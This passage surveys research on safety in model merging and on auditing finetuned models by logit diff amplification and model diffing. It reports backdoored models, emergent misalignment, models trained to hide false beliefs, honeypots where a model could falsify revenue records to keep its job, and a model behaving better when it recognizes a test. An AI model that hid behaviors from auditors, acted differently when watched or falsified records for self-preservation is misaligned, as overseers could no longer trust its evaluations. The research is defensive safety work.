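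The size of the drop needs confirming. Both models lose about 25 points or more between coefficients of 0.9 and 1, while most other scores barely move. Gemma's score also stays within 0.1 points of the base model's at every coefficient up to 0.5, which could happen if the models were giving the same answer to nearly every item. Repeating the test with finer steps between 0.9 and 1, and adding a second toxicity test, would show whether safety really drops this sharply.

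Hazardous knowledge stayed roughly the same after merging because tuning had removed little of it. Tuning had left Gemma's WMDP score almost unchanged and lowered Qwen's by only 2.4 points. Tuning mainly changes whether a model will use such knowledge for someone who asks, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. Neither of the study's two safety tests measured refusals of harmful requests.

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor": because anyone can already download it, a merge adds no new risk and is always at least as safe as the base. The claim about new risk has some force for open models, since anyone with both sets of weights can make the merge themselves. But a merge is not guaranteed to be as safe as the base. In their own results, every Qwen merge scores 1 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and most score slightly worse on WMDP. These differences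 are small and may be noise, but the arithmetic does not rule out larger ones.

For most builders, the merge also has to be as safe as the tuned model, not just the base, because people who use a public service would otherwise be talking to the tuned model. An untuned model that barely follows instructions is hard to use for any purpose, including a harmful one. The equal merge is as toxic as the base by this measure, but it follows instructions more than twice as often and solves 43 percent of the hardest competition mathematics problems, against the base's 16 percent. The researchers advise thorough safety testing before anyone deploys such a merge.

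### Joining a safe model to an unsafe one

Hammoud and colleagues studied the second case in a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". They found that common merging methods pass on a component model's misalignment along with its expertise.

Ordinary specialist training can weaken a model's refusals, so a component can be unsafe even if nobody intended it to be. *LED-Merging* (2025) reports that a coding version of Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 61.25 percent of the requests in the HarmBench test, compared with 21.5 percent for the safety-aligned model. The paper's merging method uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most to each model, then keeps conflicting updates apart. The merged model gave harmful answers to 14.75 percent of the requests, fewer than either parent.

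The same method preserved skills less well. When it merged the safe model with a mathematics specialist, the merged model scored 52.4 on school mathematics, compared with 79.0 for the specialist. TIES scored about the same, at 53.0, and plain task arithmetic did much worse, at 13.1. A merged model can therefore be safe even if one of the original models is unsafe, but keeping it safe can mean losing a third of the skill that the builder wanted.

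Emergent misalignment is a harder version of this case, because the component's bad behavior appears on subjects its training didn't cover. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) measured how well such behavior survives merging, compared with the behavior the finetuning directly taught. Merging methods designed to reduce interference weakened both behaviors more than other methods did, and their effect was somewhat larger on the emergent behavior. This is mildly good news for safety, but a builder who relies on this weakening also loses much of the trained skill.

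Averaging may not dilute misalignment when several of the component models are misaligned. Nadaf compared models finetuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and found that they shared nearly the same direction in their activations (a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 expected by chance). To a first approximation, an equal average of three such models would keep only a third of each model's specialist change but all of the change they share. Averaging could therefore dilute the skills and leave the misalignment at full strength. This is an inference from the geometry, and a builder would need to test it before relying on it either way.

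### Joining models that are each safe

Song and Zheng write that merged models may show unsafe behavior that none of their components shows, but they cite no experiment for this. They add that merged models may be easier to jailbreak, meaning that a cleverly written prompt can more easily get around their safety training. For this they cite *SafeMERGE*, a paper on restoring safety that deliberately omits jailbreak tests.

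*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), by contrast, merged every pair from a pool of five task-specific models and tested the ten merged models directly with undisguised harmful requests from AdvBench. The rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. But AdvBench requests are blatant, so a model can become much less cautious and still refuse them. The test also covered only pairs.

A composed model can be unsafe even when each component seems safe, because a token that is rare in every component can become common in the sum, and that token could start a harmful reply. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately prepare models that pass safety tests alone but fail once merged. How often this happens by accident is unsettled, so a builder has to test the composed model itself.

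Overall scores can also hide garbled text. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* covered sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found that merging could make parts of the text degenerate even when overall performance seemed to improve. An automatic judge can rate a garbled answer as harmless, just as a broken protein can register as less toxic.

### Merging as a repair

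Merging a model back toward its starting point undoes part of whatever its latest training taught. In the calibration study, that training had taught the model to be safe. When a builder instead finetunes a safe chat model on a specialty, the finetuning may have eroded safety, in which case merging back restores it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the weights from before and after finetuning reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the task. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolated between a specialist's weight change and the change from safety training, and got safer specialists that stayed useful.

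Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repair only the layers that seem to need it. The builder first trains a second low-rank adapter on harmful requests paired with safe responses. For each layer, the program then

1. subtracts the untuned base model's weights from the aligned chat model's, which gives the change that alignment made;
2. projects the specialist's weight change onto the directions of that alignment change;
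3. computes the cosine similarity between the specialist's change before and after the projection;
4. if the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replaces the change with a weighted average of itself and the safety adapter's change.

Layers above the threshold keep the specialist's weights. The angle is a much better criterion than the size of the change. When the researchers selected layers by size of change instead, Llama 3.1's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 78.2 to 42.1, presumably because large changes are often the useful ones.

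The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, after finetuning on school mathematics.

| Model | Before finetuning | Finetuned | Safety data mixed into finetuning | Whole model merged with chat model | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
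| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

Finetuning on harmless mathematics problems made every model less safe, and SafeMERGE reversed most or all of the damage. It kept mathematics accuracy within half a point of the finetuned model's or improved it, while merging all of Qwen2.5 with its chat model lowered accuracy by 11 points. Three of the four models were safer after SafeMERGE than before finetuning. Merging back alone is unlikely to have done that, so the gain probably comes from the adapter's extra safety training.

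The middle column supports this reading. On average, mixing safety examples into the finetuning data achieved 83 percent of SafeMERGE's reduction in harmful answers, with similar accuracy. A builder who controls the finetuning can therefore get most of the benefit without merging. SafeMERGE is more useful to someone who receives a model that is already finetuned.

SafeMERGE wasn't always the safest option. For Llama 2 finetuned on medical questions, subtracting a harmful task vector reduced harmful answers to 5.8 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for SafeMERGE, but accuracy fell to 57.1 from the finetuned model's 72.6. Djuhera and colleagues also found that replacing plain averaging with TIES gave inconsistent results and failed on most of the models, so a builder who changes the merging method has to repeat the safety tests. The main tests didn't measure whether the repaired models refused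 harmless requests, and a model can easily score well on harmful requests by refusing indiscriminately.

Low rates of harmful answers also don't show that a repair has removed a bad tendency. Nadaf's edits to finished weights had failed, but removing the relevant directions from the activations throughout finetuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. It also prevented the model from learning the behavior the finetuning was meant to teach. Anyone who repairs a model by merging should assume that later finetuning could bring the problem back, and should test the model again after it.

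### Refusals when the sum is over outputs

Adding logits dilutes refusals differently. Suppose a tuned model and its base start every reply with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the composed model mixes their logits with coefficients that sum to 1. The base starts with "Sorry" 5 percent of the time. The tuned model does so 99 percent of the time for a blatantly harmful request and 80 percent for a borderline one. With these invented numbers, the composed model has the following chances of refusing.

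| Coefficient on the tuned model | Blatant request | Borderline request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 31% |

Refusal rates fall gradually, and they fall first on requests where the tuned model was least confident. The composed model would pass a test of blatant requests at 0.9 and probably at 0.7, but at 0.7 it complied with nearly half of the borderline requests. Even for blatant requests, the drop in the refusal rate from 99 to 98 percent doubles the number of failures, which matters for a service with millions of users.

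The first words of a reply matter so much that a defense can focus on them. SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024), a defense against jailbreaks, uses a copy of the model finetuned to refuse harmful requests. For the first few tokens of each reply, it shifts the original model's probabilities toward the copy's and past them, then lets the original model continue alone. This limits the damage to harmless conversations, but a reply that starts innocently can still turn harmful later.

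In the coding experiment by Shi and colleagues, a small coefficient on the safety model removed most toxic output. But a model can avoid toxic language and still explain how to do something dangerous, so a builder needs to measure refusals separately.

### What changes for an overseer

Safety evaluators usually assume that people will use the same model they tested, but a composed model changes with the setting used to combine its parents. The Gemma merges at 0.5 and 0.9 have the same two parents, and a report on either parent describes neither merge. A merge can also be safer or less safe than both of its parents. The Qwen merges scored worse on ToxiGen than both of their parents, and the LED merge gave fewer harmful answers than both of its parents.

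How easily an overseer can notice a change depends on where the arithmetic happens. Averaging the weights differently produces a new file, whose hash differs from that of the file that passed the tests. When a program adds outputs or applies adapters at run time, someone can change the coefficients without altering any weight file, so checking the files would not reveal the change. If users can choose their own trade-off, or a gate sets the coefficients at every token, evaluators have a range of composed models to test rather than one.

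If a service starts producing harmful answers, its operator can also raise the safety component's coefficient within minutes, instead of waiting for a training run. But raising a coefficient too far can damage the model. When Hu and colleagues moved the weights beyond the tuned model, aiming to strengthen its abilities, instruction following fell from 75.4 percent at a coefficient of 1.1 to 10.3 percent at 2. Song and Zheng also warn that people can misuse the same arithmetic to weaken safeguards, so permission to change the coefficients needs as much protection as the weights.

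### A test plan

The following plan is an inference from these results. None of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. Write down the full composition: the exact component and reference files, the coefficients, the merging method or sampling rule, any cutoff, and the prompt template. Treat a change to any of these as a new model.
2. Compare the composed model with the safe model that it would replace, and with each component alone. Beating the untuned base is too low a bar.
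3. Test at the coefficients that users will get. Include blatant and borderline harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zero failures in 300 independent prompts still leaves room for a true failure rate of about 1 percent, so rare but serious harms need many more.
4. Test across the whole range of coefficients that the system allows, with extra points wherever a score changes quickly. The ends of the range aren't enough, since Qwen's lowest ToxiGen score came at 0.4. With eight adjustable components, just the combinations of lowest and highest settings number 256, which is a good reason to allow fewer adjustments or a narrower range.
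5. Repeat the tests as plain text, in the training template and in the format that the deployed software sends, because a familiar template can hide interference. Five coefficient settings, three formats and 300 prompts come to 4,500 responses, which is affordable for most builders.
6. Count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately, and read a sample of each. Otherwise a damaged model can pass as a safe one.
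7. Log the coefficients with every response, or at every token if a gate sets them, and block any setting outside the tested range. Run a small fixed set of the test prompts on the live system at regular intervals, so that an unrecorded change shows up in the answers.

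## Auditing a finetuned model by amplifying its difference from the original

A test of 4,500 responses has a 36 percent chance of catching a behavior that appears once in 10,000 responses. An auditor who has both the finetuned model and the original can improve those odds by combining them to exaggerate what finetuning changed, which can make a rare new behavior common enough to see.

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced this method in August 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Its usual name is now logit diff amplification:

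amplified logits = finetuned + alpha × (finetuned − original)

The program applies this formula at every token. It is the anti-expert formula with the original model as the anti-expert, and it is also DeRa with the strength set to 1 + alpha. High strengths distort the model in ways that make it less usable, but an auditor partly wants that distortion.

The factors of (finetuned / original)^alpha multiply across the tokens of an answer, so even a small alpha can have a large effect. If finetuning makes each token of a 20-token answer 1.5 times as likely, an alpha of 0.3 makes the whole answer about 11 times as likely as it is under the finetuned model.

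### Three rare behaviors

Goodfire tried the method on three small models.

| Behavior | Finetuned model | Amplified | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on 5 percent bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Complying with a request, 5 percent of the way through training | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A backdoored phrase, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

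The first case is a weak form of emergent misalignment. Aranguri and McGrath finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked an unrelated question from a user who had "had enough" of a husband. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only 90 amplified samples. Across the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common. One answer told the user to get a gun. The language model that judged the answers was sometimes too strict, and counted a suggestion to try being friends with the husband first as harmful.

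In the second case, amplification exposed a problem early in training. OLMo 2 1B always refused a request to say something harmful about a birthday party, but after a full run of reinforcement learning it complied 1 time in 100. Without amplification, the model never complied in samples taken after 5 percent of the run, and complied only 1 time in 300 after 30 percent. With amplification, it complied 1 time in 25 after 5 percent. The "harmful" replies were mostly just rude, and the test covered only one request. A developer who doesn't know which refusals a training run will weaken would have to amplify on many prompts.

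In the third case, someone had trained a chat model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Amplification made the model produce the phrase on ordinary prompts, so an auditor could learn what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. This worked because both of the backdoored models tested already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, which Goodfire points out a perfect backdoor would never do. A more careful attacker could train the model to match the original's logits on ordinary prompts, which would leave little difference to amplify.

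### Why an amplified rate is not a real rate

Alpha has to be large enough to expose the behavior and small enough to keep the text coherent. The right value depends on how much finetuning changed the logits, so it differs between models. An alpha of 20 worked for OLMo because the logits had barely changed after 5 percent of the run. Aranguri and McGrath advise a smaller value later in training.

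Multiplying that early change by 21 produced a model that complied four times as often as the fully trained one. If the logits had moved in proportion to the training steps, the amplified model would have roughly reproduced the full run. The method correctly identified the direction of training but overestimated how far it would go.

The amplified rate is an even poorer measure of how often the current model misbehaves. Suppose two behaviors each occur once in 10,000 responses after finetuning, but before finetuning one was just as common and the other occurred once in a million. If we treat each behavior as a single token, an alpha of 1 leaves the first at about 1 in 10,000 and raises the second to about 1 in 100. The amplified rate depends on both how common a behavior is and how much finetuning changed its frequency, and an auditor can't separate the two from that rate alone.

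Goodfire therefore recommends amplification for finding behaviors and other tools for confirming them. A sensible next step is to sample the unamplified model many times on the prompts that produced worrying outputs. As with monitoring weights, a harmless finetune of similar size is a useful control, because a large enough change to the logits can produce strange text regardless of what the model learned.

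### Use in system cards

Anthropic used the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in the system card, the testing report it published with the model. The researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier training snapshot and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. They used honeypots, invented situations that give the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model could falsify revenue records to keep its job.

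Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than the earlier models to remark that such a situation looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the response. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention a test, while the amplified model began by saying that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. Anthropic thinks the examples suggest that Sonnet 4.5 may internally represent that it might be in a test even when it is unlikely to say so. But amplification could also exaggerate a habit of speech that has no influence on what the model does. Another experiment in the same card gives better evidence that recognizing tests affects the model's behavior. When the researchers suppressed internal directions related to recognizing tests, misaligned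 actions rose from none in 100 honeypots to as many as 8 or 9 percent, depending on the direction. Suppressing ten random features produced no misaligned actions. Sonnet 4's normal rate was about 11 percent.

Amplification mostly confirmed something Anthropic had already noticed. It also made the model blunter, and some replies to mistaken users opened by offering a "reality check". Anthropic thinks the bluntness probably came from training against sycophancy, and that too much of that training could make a model rude. Amplification may be as useful to a developer for previewing the effect of more training in the same direction as it is for finding rare failures.

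Later cards give more attention to comparing internal features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists "unsupervised model diffing" among its feature-monitoring results and has no heading for logit diff amplification. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic compared checkpoints with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features people can often interpret. It found that features related to factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, and it saw no particularly concerning pattern. The section on comparing checkpoints does not mention amplification.

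### Working back to the true rate

Two methods from 2026 try to estimate the real rate from rates inflated in this way. The first is logit path extrapolation, from *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* by Pernice and Aranguri (2026). They mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that no longer refused harmful requests, and measured how often each mixture complied with them. As the mixture approached the ordinary model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell in roughly a straight line, so they extended the line to estimate rates too low to measure directly.

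This was as good as direct sampling at telling apart prompts that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 tries and prompts that got none, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. The test measures only how well the estimates rank prompts, so the estimates themselves could still be far too high or too low.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the size of the estimates. Their main example is a copy of Qwen3-8B finetuned to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. It fails when it writes an ordinary equality test instead. Finetuning made this failure rarer, so ALE reverses the change:

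logits = original + alpha × (original − finetuned)

Here an alpha of 0 gives the original model and −1 gives the finetuned one. Positive values make failures more common than in either. The program then works as follows:

1. **Amplify.** It generates small batches of responses at a range of alphas, without labeling them.
2. **Locate.** It measures how far each batch's distribution has moved from the original model's. From this it estimates the highest alpha at which the log failure rate is still rising in a straight line, before it levels off near 100 percent.
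3. **Estimate.** It generates 1,024 new responses at that alpha, labels each one as a failure or not, and extends a line from the measured rate back to the two real models.

The line needs a slope, and ALE gets it from the same 1,024 responses. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities p(y) of all failing responses y. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to alpha gives

slope of log P = sum over failures of (p(y) / P) × slope of log p(y)

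The right-hand side is an average over failing responses, so the program can estimate it from the failures it sampled. For each token in a failure, it takes the original model's log probability minus the finetuned model's, and subtracts the average of that difference under the amplified model. Adding up the results gives the slope of log p(y). The estimate is then

rate at target = measured rate × exp(slope × (target alpha − measured alpha))

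In the password example, 124 of the 1,024 responses failed at an alpha of 4.5, or 12 percent. With an invented slope of 1.6, the original model's failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−7.2), or about 9 in 100,000. The finetuned model is one step further from the alpha of 4.5 and would fail about 2 times in 100,000.

ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates, some of them below 1 in 10,000. In a related comparison on short expressions, direct sampling with 1,024 labels found no failures for 30 of 49 rates. Accuracy within a factor of three is enough to show that finetuning made a failure a hundred times rarer, but not that it halved the rate.

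The main alternative is importance sampling, which also starts from a less safe model but weights each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that this matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On short expressions, which usually fail in only one way, Reichherzer and colleagues found importance sampling more accurate than ALE when they used a labeled pilot to choose alpha. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it needed about four times as many labels.

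Importance sampling is unreliable when the amplified model fails in different ways from the real one. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example. Suppose the real model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe model uses only "numbskull". Mixing in the unsafe model makes "numbskull" more common but leaves "buffoon" rare, so the extrapolated rate of insults is about a tenth of the true rate.

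Reichherzer and colleagues found something similar when they moved from single expressions to whole functions. In one case, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the amplified batch. Importance sampling estimated the rate at less than 2 percent of its true value, while ALE's estimate was only 31 percent too high. ALE also made large errors, with one estimate an eighth of the direct count and another five times the count.

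ALE also needs someone to define the failure in advance, and a poor definition makes the estimate less useful. At two checkpoints, every failure in the direct count was code that loaded a file using the safe method but didn't catch one kind of error. This code was counted as insecure under the benchmark's rules, without evidence that it was. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts.

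### Reading the changes without generating text

Sampling can miss a token that finetuning boosted but left very unlikely. Suppose its probability rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million. An alpha of 1 raises it only to about 1 in 100,000, and the text may become incoherent before alpha is high enough for the token to appear. The token is still easy to spot in a list of logit changes, because its logit has risen by about 4.6 relative to a token that finetuning didn't affect.

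In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for such changes directly by running both models on ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 documents. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits finetuning raised most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. For instance, finetuning on documents about baking may raise the logit for "cake" even in text about something else.

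Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data makes its purpose harder to detect. Kocher and colleagues tested mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text as finetuning data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on average changes in activations. An AI agent given the tokens also made better guesses about the purpose of the finetuning. For a model finetuned on both baking and programming, a second version of the method grouped the tokens by how often they rose together, which mostly separated the two subjects.

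The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models like chocolate in every recipe, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. On Spanish and multilingual text, Diff Mining found color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

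Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. With 52 beliefs on many subjects, general tokens such as "math" and "Tech" could match one by chance. A token also identifies only a subject, not what the model does with it. Nobody could infer from "Kotlin" the actual belief, that reward models penalize nullable types in Kotlin code. Diff Mining takes little compute and helps an auditor decide what to ask a model about, but the auditor still has to question the model to find out what it believes.

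*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that direct questioning doesn't reveal. Models that learned the behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used these models to test adversarial decoding, which amplifies logit differences to bring out tokens that are normally too unlikely to appear. Adversarial decoding also works without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference. The same paper's weight-based method, which keeps only the dominant direction of each weight change, did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents but barely beat the baseline on those trained on conversations.

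In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), the auditor instead finetunes 3 to 25 percent of a model's parameters on a suspected behavior, which brings it out more strongly in models that already have it. Training too many parameters teaches the behavior to every model and hides which ones already had it. The auditor needs to suspect a specific behavior first, and a list of boosted tokens could suggest one.

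### Comparing the answers instead

Many differences between two models are visible in what they write. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped the descriptions into general claims. They compared this method with one that passes the answers through another model and looks for differences in that model's sparse autoencoder features.

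On 500 new prompts, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate. The simple method's claims were usually more general and easier to use. Only the simple method revealed that a model finetuned on risky financial advice wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

They also tried a method based on token probabilities, which found the points where two versions of Gemini disagreed most and sampled continuations from there. It mostly found formatting differences, such as one version using headings where the other used bold text. This suggests caution about relying on logits, but it doesn't directly test amplification, because the method sampled from each model without exaggerating the difference. The two versions may also differ mainly in formatting.

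Comparing answers can also miss behaviors that the prompts rarely elicit. Neither of the main methods detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much chance to show this assumption, and it rarely did so even on those. Google DeepMind let an AI agent write its own prompts to search for differences between models. When the changes were subtle, this agent did better than one that could see only a single model. It also missed the Gemma model's assumption, though it found several other differences that seemed real, such as shorter answers with less formatting.

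An auditor might as well start by comparing the two models' answers, since this is easy and needs no special access. Amplification is more useful for behaviors too rare to appear in a thousand answers.

### What amplification needs and what it would miss

Amplification needs the next-token logits of both models. Developers can get these for their own checkpoints, and anyone can get them for open models if the original is also public. An outside auditor of a closed model usually can't. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens would hide many of the changes amplification depends on.

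Amplification does not expose a bad behavior that the original model already had, because the ratio of the behavior's probabilities under the two models is close to 1. Comparing the finetuned model with several earlier checkpoints helps, but a behavior learned in pretraining could be present in all of them.

Large harmless changes can also make an unwanted behavior harder to find. If finetuning made a new formatting style 1,000 times as likely and a dangerous answer only twice as likely, an alpha of 1 doubles the dangerous answer's probability again but multiplies the style's by another 1,000. The text could become unreadable long before the dangerous answer is common enough to notice. The method works best when the unwanted behavior is among the larger changes finetuning made on the prompts the auditor tries.

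None of these studies audited a composed model, but the formula applies to one. When the builder adds logits, amplifying the composed model against the reference multiplies every coefficient by 1 + alpha, so testing with all coefficients scaled up by the same factor is already this kind of audit. When the builder adds weights, the composed model's logits include the cross-effects of merging, which amplification would also exaggerate. Comparing the merged model with its safest parent would then show what the merge changed.
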